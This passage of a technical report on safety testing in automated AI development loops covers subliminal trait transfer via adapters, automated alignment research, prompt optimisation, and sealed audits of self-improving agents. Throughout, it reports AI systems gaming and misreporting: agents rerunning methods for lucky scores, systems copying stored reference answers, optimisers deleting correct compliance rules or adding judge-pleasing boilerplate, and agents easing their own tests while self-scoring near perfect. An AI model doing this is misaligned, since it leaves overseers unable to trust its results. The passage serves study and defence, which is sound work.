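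However, some of the rise occurred because the agent became more competent. When the researchers read the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe, they found that in some of them the experience had only taught the agent the right output format. This was the main cause in 39 per cent of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household benchmark. The agent had previously tried those tasks and failed, rather than refusing them. A safety test should record refusals and failed attempts separately, so that it does not count an agent's inability to do a task as caution.

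Storing examples of refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer ordinary tasks. A team that adds refusals to a memory has to measure both harm and task completion.

### Adapters and merged models

In open models, hidden traits pass more easily through adapters than through full fine-tuning, even though an adapter's small size can make it look like a minor change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the adapter's rank, which is the number of columns in the matrix B described earlier. When the teacher favoured wolves, the student named wolves in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model. Full fine-tuning removed the effect.

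The rank with the strongest effect also depends on the trait. It was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and the eagle preference was weak at rank 8. A dataset that produces a harmless adapter at one rank may therefore still produce a harmful one at another. This matters for loops that generate adapters automatically, because they may vary their settings from one candidate to the next.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that penalties that explicitly limit how far training can change a model strengthened the transfer, as did more data. They suspect that these constraints favour simple solutions, and a general shift towards the teacher may be simpler than learning each number pattern separately. Full fine-tuning, which does not use low-rank adapters, is not a dependable defence either, since Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*,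 transmitted biases this way when they steered the teacher instead of prompting it.

An adapter's effect can also depend on a few words in the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained adapters under Qwen's standard system prompt and then switched them on only while the model processed the word "Qwen". This recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. At rank 32, removing the system prompt cut the wolf rate from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

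Most defences require knowing the trait in advance. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer one that does not. The suspected teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same model. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, whereas the skills needed for chess or arithmetic should vary. The method therefore looks for the direction

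û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 along a skill direction. The average points mostly at the skill, 6 against 1. Dividing each average by its variance gives 6/16 = 0.375 for the skill and 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait, so the trait now stands out.

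A developer can exaggerate the direction to see what it does, then remove it. In tests with animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, exaggerating the direction made the model bring up the animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait. It also assumes that the trait does not help with the tasks. Egan and colleagues consider this assumption safe for preferences and personas, but it looks weaker for reward hacking in a development loop, where cheating may be what made the teacher's scores high.

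The same arithmetic shows why a merged model needs its own test, even if every model merged into it has passed. Merging combines several fine-tuned models by averaging or adding their weight changes. Suppose four adapters from one teacher each have a trait component of 1 and a task component of 6, and the task components point in unrelated directions. Averaging leaves the trait at 1 but shrinks the combined task component to 6/√4 = 3, so the trait's relative size doubles. Adding the changes instead raises the trait to 4, so a trait too weak to notice in any single adapter could become visible. These figures are calculated, not measured on merged models, and real adapters interact in less orderly ways.

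### Loops that improve safety

The loops Shao and colleagues studied optimised task performance, and their scores did not reward safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built loops that optimise safety directly. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on one fault, such as deception, flattery or compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent proposes a training method, uses it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receives a score. It repeats this process for up to 48 hours.

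The score combines results from three to five safety benchmarks. Each result is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes, and the score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 53 per cent. The agents never see the test examples. A separate monitor checks their code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualifies methods that clearly damage general ability.

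For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. A further test used simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and the selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost all of them. About three quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs as training data, so self-generated data can improve safety when the loop selects for safety. Results from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

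Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the automated methods closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 per cent. The comparison gives the automated methods an advantage, because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

The check on general ability can miss falls of up to 11 to 13 points, because it rejects a method only if the confidence intervals before and after training do not overlap. On a test of following instructions, all ten winning methods scored lower than the untrained model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but each fall was within the allowed uncertainty. Chance is unlikely to explain all ten falls, even though some of the comparisons share a starting model. If a loop applied this check afresh in every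 round, such losses could add up.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), mostly by rerunning the same method to try for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the count may be too low. People also miss some cases. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well overlooked an agent that was gaming the metric.

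In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent with about 2,400 examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The method depends on having a benchmark or an audit for the fault, so it does not cover traits nobody has thought of. The researchers did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

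### What to test after each update

Testing should begin with the teacher, the model that generates the data, before it writes any. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on both the teacher's alignment and the content of the data, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing the teacher directly. Such a test can fail if the teacher behaves well only when it is being evaluated. Cloud and colleagues single out this case and therefore call for safety evaluations that go deeper than behaviour.

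After an update, the team should test the new version with harmful requests it ought to refuse, ordinary requests it ought to fulfil, and neutral questions that might reveal a new preference. It should repeat these tests with the system prompt used in training, with the product's system prompt, and with none, because the owl and wolf preferences appeared under one prompt and vanished under another. The team should also test an agent with its current memory, tools and workflow enabled. Testing the bare model would have missed the entire fall in refusals from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, because the model's weights had not changed.

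The team should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor, because a slow decline can go unnoticed if each fall is small enough to be tolerated or hidden by chance variation. With 200 harmful requests, a fall in refusals from 95 to 94 per cent is less than half the standard error of the difference. After ten such falls, to 85 per cent, the difference from the original is more than three times the standard error.

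If the new version shows a change, a control student can help find the cause. To make one, the team trains a second copy of the starting model on the same prompts, but with answers from a trusted model, keeping the adapter settings and number of examples the same. A change that appears in both students probably comes from the task or the training method. If only the first student changes, the teacher is the likely source. Training runs vary, so one pair is weak evidence, and it is better to train several before an important decision.

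This comparison is possible only if the team knows where its data came from. A file of numbers that looks clean may still shift a student model towards a preference for owls or towards misalignment, depending on which model wrote the file and whether the student shares that model's starting weights. The team should therefore keep a lineage record for each batch that includes the generator's exact version, the model it was built from, its system prompt, any adapter in use, and every model that later rephrased or scored the batch.

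With that record, a developer can choose a generator from an unrelated model family. Doing so blocked the transfer in most of the number experiments, but the protection is incomplete. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and co-workers in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different architectures. A generator from another family can also pass on visible errors as easily as any other.

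After a failure, the record also shows which models were trained on a misaligned generator's output, including those whose data passed every filter. Repairing these models may be easier than finding the fault. Askin and colleagues restored alignment in most of their models with good examples from almost any subject or type of task. But Shao and colleagues recovered only part of the safety that Absolute-Zero had lost, so developers should repeat the same tests on the repaired model.

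## Reviewing prompts rewritten by a machine

In prompt optimisation, software rewrites a system's prompts to raise its score without changing its weights. A person can read a rewritten prompt before it goes into use, but cannot read an adapter. Reading can reveal a shortcut, but a reviewer who only reads will miss other faults, including some that remove most of the system's accuracy.

### How GEPA searches for a better prompt

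Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that starts with a simple prompt, a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a limit on the number of trial runs. GEPA sets some of the tasks aside for validation. It then keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the original, and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the system with it on a small batch of tasks.
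2. Collect the system's reasoning, its scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as compiler errors.
3. Give this material to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool with a record of its parent, and score it on every validation task.

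During the search, GEPA selects a prompt to rewrite from those that score best on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. Always rewriting the prompt with the highest average score tends to use up the runs on one idea. When no runs remain, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Suppose prompt A scores 0.9 on three validation tasks and 0 on a fourth, B scores 0.2 on the three and 0.9 on the fourth, and C scores 0.8 on all four. GEPA picks A for rewriting three times in four and B one time in four. It never picks C, which leads on no task, although C has the highest average and would be the final answer if the search stopped there. If the fourth task has a faulty answer key, B leads only because it gives the wrong answer, yet a quarter of rewrites build on it. A reviewer should therefore check which tasks make a prompt eligible for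 rewriting.

GEPA works well on its benchmarks, where it raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9 across six tasks. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9 and used 24,000 runs per task, about six times as many as GEPA. Reinforcement learning still did better than GEPA on competition mathematics, with 38 per cent against 32. On four of the tasks, GEPA's way of picking which prompt to rewrite gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

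### A broken prompt that won, and other failures

These results depend on a trustworthy score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) is a field report on prompt-optimisation loops that ran for months in production with untrustworthy scores. The loops covered ten test suites, nine on contracts and compliance policies and one on code quality.

One loop tuned a judge's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of codebases closer to reference scores. The optimiser replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then returned prose without ratings. The program that read this output caught the errors and silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the new prompt. Only a human audit caught the missing rubric.

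A constant rating can beat a real judge because most codebases are near the middle of the scale. Suppose the right ratings for five codebases are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates too high and gives 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 has an average error of 1.0, while rating all five 3 gives an error of 0.4. In Wahi's loop, 0.92 was the error of a rule that ignored the code, so the original judge had been doing worse than a constant rating. Scoring the constant beforehand would have shown this. Counting how often the program filled in a default would also have exposed the broken prompt immediately.

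Another silent default did more damage. A program that imported human reviewers' decisions labelled a contract compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One mislabelled agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the system under test correctly flagged the omission, the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse at its job.

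In a third case, the labels were correct, but a judge that compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimiser added an instruction to wrap every explanation in boilerplate containing those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the system's precision in finding defects did not change. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the two percentages probably cover different sets of cases. Each compliance suite has at most 19 cases, and no single total of 19 or fewer can produce both percentages.

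Some systems got perfect scores without any rewriting. They had access to files, found results stored from earlier tests, and copied the expected answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases, one system scored 100 per cent with access to files and tools and 68.1 per cent without it. Wahi found the same pattern in five other suites, where scores without that access ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 per cent.

A faulty reference answer in one of the 47 cases revealed the copying by accident. It required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No real analysis of the case would produce that answer, so a perfect score meant that the system had access to the reference answers.

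### Why a better rubric was not enough

Wahi first tried to fix the code-quality judge by improving its instructions. The judge scored code too generously, which a stricter rubric should have corrected. For instance, it gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained production passwords and discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

After four rounds of changes to the rubric, exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3 to 42.6 per cent. Wahi then left the rubric unchanged and made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. Agreement rose to 51.9 per cent, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

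Wahi concludes that limiting what a model can do works better than asking it to behave differently. The idea is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. Exact matches rose from 23 to 28 out of 54 codebases, and the judge had started with 25. A calibrated model rather than a person also supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54. Results on a tuning set of 15 codebases were even more misleading, because the prompt that reached 80 per cent agreement there reached 51.9 per cent overall.

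### How PROCTOR divides the work

Wahi designed PROCTOR to limit the effect of the judge's errors, on the assumption that the judge will stay unreliable. The system splits the loop into four roles. The critic reads failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not write prompt text. The optimiser drafts a small edit, but cannot test or apply it. The teacher, also a language model, judges whether the edit is concise, workable and likely to help with cases other than the ones that led to it. These three have no tools and no memory of earlier rounds. Only the fourth, a coordinating agent, can run tests and change the prompt.

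An edit has to pass three checks, in order of cost:

- Fixed rules reject an edit that adds more than one example, makes more than two changes to the instructions, or tells the system to read files, browse or run commands. They also reject it if the prompt no longer loads or its required output format has changed. The limit on changes rises to five if the critic has called for a restructuring.
- The Teacher reads the edit. It can reject what the rules allow, but cannot approve what they reject.
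- The coordinating agent applies the edit, runs the training cases again, and restores the old prompt if fewer of them pass.

After a rejection, the optimiser can revise its draft up to three times. In one run on 100 cases, the three advisory models used about 15,000 tokens and the evaluation used about 45 million, so this kind of review adds almost nothing to the token use of a loop that already runs such tests.

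Suites with at least 20 cases also have a held-out set. The coordinating agent divides the cases once, never shows the held-out ones to the other models, and reads only the overall pass rate. In the 100-case run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalised, but 10.5 points amounts to only two cases, and repeating an unchanged test can shift the result by one case.

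Finally, PROCTOR deliberately includes impossible cases modelled on the full stop. Wahi calls these cases canaries. If the system passes one, the team investigates before trusting any score. The optimiser should not see canaries among the failures, or it may write a rule to pass them. A system that copies answers selectively can also escape detection by failing the canary.

The last check, running the cases again, would not have stopped two of the worst failures, because deleting the tax rules and adding the boilerplate both raised the pass rate. Held-out cases would not have helped either if they carried the same wrong labels or the same judge scored them. The remaining defence against both failures is a reader who asks why the optimiser deleted a correct rule or why every explanation needs the same preamble. In PROCTOR that reader is the Teacher, a language model with weaknesses like the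 judge's.

### Thirteen interventions in about 50 rounds

Wahi's log contains 13 rejections or reversions:

| Reason | Count | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | The fixed rules and the Teacher had approved all six |
| Edit told the system to read files or run commands | 3 | Rejected before the Teacher saw it |
| Too many examples | 2 | The optimiser's own instructions allowed three |
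| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 | Promoted first, and caught by a person |
| System passed an impossible case | 1 | It had copied stored answers |

The six reversions are the most useful result. The Teacher had read and approved each of the reverted edits, and one of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Reading the edits did not show how they would change the system's behaviour. The log omits the bad edits that the Teacher rejected, so it can't be used to calculate what share of bad edits the Teacher missed.

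The total of 13 overstates what the automatic checks achieved. The gutted prompt got through, and the two rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions and the fixed rules set different limits. That mismatch only caused a retry, but a team should keep such limits in a single file that both the optimiser and the checks read. Retries are also risky because the optimiser retains the Teacher's objections while it revises. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be more acceptable to the Teacher.

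The report is a record of experience rather than a controlled test. Wahi did not run a parallel loop without the checks or count the good edits that the checks rejected. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate came from a single run, and every model belonged to one proprietary family. Wahi has released no code or data, so nobody else can reproduce the numbers. The report is strong evidence that these failures happen in real use, but weak evidence of how often they happen or how many of them PROCTOR prevents.

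### Where a bad strategy can settle

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a companion paper with no new experiments on language models, compares three places where a loop can store a strategy that exploits its score. These are weights, prompts, and selection, in which the system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score.

| | Weights | Selection | Prompts |
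|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's numbers | Which of several answers the user receives | Instructions, examples or stored notes |
| What a reviewer can read | Very little | The rejected answers and their scores | The whole change |
| How to undo it | Restore an earlier model | Change the scorer or draw fewer answers | Restore the earlier text |
| Main danger | The fault is hard to find and remove | More draws turn up rarer scoring errors | A small edit can have a large effect |

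Selecting the best-scored answer can make a rare fault common without any learning. Wahi constructs a system with five possible answers, each with a true quality and a measured score. The most overrated answer appears only 0.5 per cent of the time but gets the top score, although its true quality is 0.1. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.31. Returning the best-scored of 10 answers raises the average quality to 0.67 and the average score to 0.81. With 100 answers, the average score rises to 0.95, but the average quality falls to 0.29, because the overrated answer is now selected 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

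Selecting the best of n answers can shift a system's output only so far. The KL divergence, the usual measure of distance between two probability distributions, cannot exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. Capping a prompt's length or number of edits sets no comparable limit on behaviour. Even a small change can cause a large loss of quality. In a second version of the example, where the score overrates a poor answer that is already common, a tightly restricted stand-in for prompt editing raises the score from 0.75 to 0.87 but cuts the true quality from 0.31 to 0.04.

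Prompts are also easier to move between models than adapters are. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts with Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged in another company's model, GPT-4.1 Mini, where they raised the average score by 9 points. A shortcut written as a plain instruction could probably spread the same way. If a prompt makes a shortcut more common and the loop then fine-tunes on the highest-scoring outputs, the shortcut can also enter the model's weights. Deleting the line from the prompt then no longer removes the behaviour, just as retiring the Nerdy personality did not remove the goblins.

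### When the prompt states the shortcut

The best evidence that reading prompts is worthwhile comes from experiments published in November 2026. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks whose scores rewarded the wrong behaviour:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following it.
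- Users asked about delusional beliefs. The score rewarded agreement with users who trusted AI too much, and sensible answers to everyone else.
- The model linked two words through common phrases and then had to criticise its own links. A judge read the criticism and marked the links down for it, so the model scored higher if it kept quiet.

A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did the tasks, and stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rewrote its prompt. For comparison, the researchers trained the same Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning. For each answer that exploited the score, they used a monitoring model to check whether the strategy was stated in the prompt or, for the trained models, in the written reasoning.

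Prompts that often caused reward hacking usually stated the strategy openly. In the word task, one prompt told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt. Among systems that hacked this task more than 60 per cent of the time, the monitor found the strategy in 93 per cent of cases when the optimiser had been looking for shortcuts. For systems above the same threshold, it found the strategy in about 1 per cent of cases when it read the trained models' reasoning. Two people who labelled a sample agreed with the monitoring and scoring models 88 per cent of the time.

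A stated strategy can also be deleted. Biddulph and Carroll had another model edit the prompts and then measured a true score that did not reward the shortcut. Hacking fell and the true score rose in all three tasks. The word task was the hardest:

| Prompt in the word task | True score | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited by a model that knew the shortcut | 0.49 | 25% |
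| Edited by a model with only a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. It failed here because the editing model's input included an instruction to leave out criticism but didn't indicate that every user had asked for criticism. Human and machine reviewers therefore need typical requests alongside the prompt.

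Two features of the experiments favour prompts over written reasoning. The researchers deliberately chose shortcuts that a model can take without writing out any reasoning, so the trained models had little need to mention them. For complicated exploits, such as those in long coding tasks, they expect reasoning to be about as revealing as a prompt. Three of the four versions of GEPA also included an instruction to look for shortcuts, which an ordinary loop would not have. Without that instruction, GEPA seldom found the shortcut in the last two tasks. Only one such run in the word task hacked more than 60 per cent of the time, and the monitor found the strategy in 32 per cent of that run's cases. This is still well above 1 per cent, but it is the result of a single run.

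A clean prompt is evidence only about what the optimiser added. The whole system may still behave badly, because the model can already have a fault that the prompt does not mention. In an earlier version of the word task, for example, the Qwen3 model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt was, so the optimised prompts did not need to discourage self-criticism.

### Readable text with unexpected effects

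Wahi argues that being able to read an instruction is different from being able to predict its effects. In an extreme example, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for harmless-looking text that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The winning prompt kept the original instructions and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on 30 problems, with five attempts each, fell from 76 to 10 per cent. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer.

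Ordinary edits to a prompt can have unexpected effects, though a search for damage will find worse cases. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had found no problem. After users complained about quality, staff removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after its release. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt.

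An instruction's position in a prompt can matter as much as its content. When Wahi removed file access from a system, four cases timed out because the prompt still contained an instruction to open a file. Adding an instruction below it to skip that step fixed two of the four. Placing a nearly identical instruction above the old one, with a note that it took priority, fixed all four.

These examples lowered a score, so a broad enough test would catch them. Text that raises the score without stating the shortcut is a harder problem. In rare cases, Biddulph and Carroll found prompts that did this. One recommended technical jargon, which the model then used to support users' delusions. Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful reader to notice that such a line looks odd or unnecessary. To check, the team can delete the line and measure the result with something other than the judge whose score the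 loop optimizes.

### A worked review of one prompt change

The following change, products and numbers are invented. An assistant answers customers' questions about a warranty, and a judge scores the answers. On 200 test questions, a rewritten prompt raises the judge's acceptance rate from 71 to 83 per cent. The optimiser's explanation is that the old answers were "unclear". It made four edits:

- Deleted: "If the terms do not settle the question, refer the customer to staff."
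- Added: "Begin with 'Under your warranty terms'."
- Added: "Always give a definite answer."
- Added: "The battery warranty is 12 months."

The reviewer starts with the deletion, because a missing rule is easier to overlook than a new one. The old rule was correct, so the reviewer needs a reason for removing it that is unrelated to the score, and the explanation does not contain one. The reviewer then runs the mechanical checks and finds that all 200 answers load properly and that the program filled in no default scores. PROCTOR's limit of two edits would have sent the change back at this point, but this loop has no such limit.

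As Wahi recommends, the reviewer asks whether each added rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. The battery rule would not be, because the warranty gives 12 months for batteries sold since January 2025 but 24 months for older ones. The optimiser wrote this general rule from three failed questions, all about new batteries.

Staff have already worked out the right answers to the 200 questions. The terms settle 160 of them, and the right answer to the other 40 is a referral. The reviewer tests each edit separately, but treats the deletion and the demand for definite answers as one edit because they do the same thing.

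| Prompt | Judge accepts (of 200) | Right where the terms settle it (of 160) | Right where they do not (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 142 | 128 | 32 |
| All edits | 166 | 130 | 6 |
| Opening phrase only | 155 | 128 | 32 |
| Definite answers, no referral | 152 | 127 | 6 |
| Battery rule only | 144 | 131 | 32 |

With all the edits, the judge accepts 24 more answers, but the number of right answers falls from 160 to 136. The whole loss comes from questions the terms don't settle, where the assistant now invents an answer. The opening phrase adds 13 acceptances but no right answers, like the boilerplate in Wahi's report. The battery rule may help slightly, although a gain of three answers could be luck.

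The reviewer rejects the change and sends the battery rule back as a separate candidate that includes both sale dates. The judge also needs repair, because it still gives higher scores to answers with the opening phrase or confident guesses, and the optimiser will find another prompt wording that produces them. Before the loop restarts, the team adds the 40 unsettled questions to the acceptance rule and scores them against the staff's answers instead of using the judge.

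## Keeping the tests out of the reach of the system being tested

In the warranty example, the optimiser could rewrite the prompt, but not the 200 test questions or the staff's answers. In many loops, however, the agent that improves a program also maintains its tests, because people cannot write a new specification after every edit. The program's score can then rise because the program got better or because the tests got easier.

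### How the measure moves with the thing measured

Suppose a program passes 60 per cent of its tests. An agent rewrites both the program and the tests, and the new program passes 95 per cent of the new tests. To find out where the 35 points came from, a reviewer can run each program on both sets of tests (the figures are invented):

| | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 60% | 90% |
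| New program | 50% | 95% |

The old program would have scored 90 per cent on the new tests, so the change of tests accounts for 30 of the 35 points. On the old tests, the new program scores 10 points lower than the old one. The new tests may still be better, for instance if the old ones contained mistakes, but someone other than the agent has to decide that.

An agent can end up with weak tests without intending to. If a loop keeps whichever pair of program and tests scores highest, it will select easier tests as readily as a better program. An agent may also carefully test every situation it has considered and still miss failures in the ones it has not.

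### High self-scores for failing programs

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how far an agent's own score can differ from a hidden one. Seven language models wrote programs that play five Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote both the program and the tests.

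The model's own tests produce the self-score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The hidden score is the program's average over 30 complete games that the model never sees. These games run under changed conditions. For example, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

With no check on what the models changed, all 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs scored below random play. That count slightly overstates how bad the results were, because six of the 15 programs lost every point in Pong, where random play does almost as badly. GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 in every game, but its program lost every point in Pong and scored nothing in Seaquest, where random play averages 68. In Breakout it scored 7.4, compared with 30.5 for a human player.

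Some of the gap does not depend on who wrote the tests, since a human tester who did not know about the repeated actions might also have missed them. But the hidden conditions cannot explain why runs lost good programs they had already found. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-score stayed near 1.00 throughout, so its tests detected neither the losses nor the recovery.

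### Six rules for accepting a change

Guo and colleagues propose a sealed acceptance loop, which they call SEAL. The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but a separate audit decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. The audit is an ordinary program that plays a fixed set of games, not a judge model. It has to meet four conditions:

- The system fixes the audit's cases and playing conditions, so the agent cannot choose easy ones.
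- The agent sees neither the cases, nor the conditions, nor the audit scores.
- The agent learns only whether the loop accepted or rejected its candidate.
- A candidate that does clearly worse than the incumbent never replaces it. After a rejection, the loop restores the old program together with its old tests.

If the incumbent's audit score is b and the candidate's is c, the loop accepts the candidate when

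c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where δ is a fixed tolerance and ρ a proportional one. With b = 14, ρ = 5 per cent and a smaller δ, any candidate that scores at least 13.3 passes. (Small permitted falls can still add up over many rounds.) Withholding the scores limits what the agent can learn about the audit. Ten verdicts of accept or reject carry at most 10 bits of information, while ten numerical scores can carry far more.

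The researchers compared this loop with five other rules on Breakout. Each entry is the average final hidden score of three runs, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst runs.

| Model | No check | Tests may only get stricter | Must beat a trivial program | Must pass own tests | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
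| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

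All six models did better on average with the sealed audit than with no check. If the audit made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 64. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Doubao's best and worst runs with the audit were 52 points apart, and the worst must have scored below 18, less than the model's average with no check.

Requiring stricter tests or a win over a trivial program left four of the six models worse off than having no check, while self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00. An agent can make its tests stricter about situations that hardly matter, and a program can still beat a trivial one after losing most of its ability. Neither rule requires comparing the candidate with the incumbent under conditions the agent did not choose.

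The rules in the table did not all have the same number of candidates to choose from, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on four models, with the same number for every rule. The average hidden score was 7.7 with no check, 13.9 when candidates had to pass the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. Like the sealed audit, the self-test rule restores the old version after a rejection, so most of the improvement in this comparison came from being able to keep the old version. The sealed audit added 1.5 points over the self-test rule.

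In 12 further comparisons on three other games, the audit raised the score in nine, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one. In the two ties, the models lost every point in Pong with or without the audit. An agent has to find a good program before an audit can protect it.

The audit can also select the worse program. In a longer DeepSeek run, the loop accepted a candidate that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden score from 17.6 to 13.8. None of the 19 later candidates scored above 8.0 on the audit, so the loop rejected them all and never recovered the better version.

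### The limit on any gate that uses only the agent's evidence

As with a judge, f is the share of good candidates that a gate rejects and β the share of bad ones that it accepts. A bad candidate here is one that performs worse than the incumbent. Guo and colleagues prove that for any gate that relies only on what the agent can see,

f + β ≥ 1 − TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between how often good and bad candidates produce any particular kind of evidence. The more alike good and bad candidates look, the more mistakes the gate must make, however the evidence is weighed.

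To prove this, suppose a gate accepts some set of observations, which good candidates produce with probability 1 − f and bad ones with probability β. The difference between these probabilities, 1 − f − β, cannot exceed TV.

Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes the agent's tests, and 95 per cent of good candidates pass but so do 90 per cent of bad ones. The total variation distance (TV) between good and bad candidates' test results is then 0.05, so the share of good candidates rejected (f) and the share of bad candidates accepted (β) must add up to at least 0.95. Accepting every candidate that passes gives f = 0.05 and β = 0.90, while rejecting everything gives f = 1 and β = 0. If a sealed audit passes 90 per cent of the good candidates and 20 per cent of the bad, accepting those that pass it gives error rates that add up to only 0.30.

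The bound allows a gate based on self-written tests to have few errors if the tests separate good candidates from bad ones well, because TV is then large. A sealed audit that fails to separate them is no better than the agent's own tests. To find out how well the tests or the audit separate candidates, a team needs some candidates whose quality it has established independently.

### When the detector is within reach

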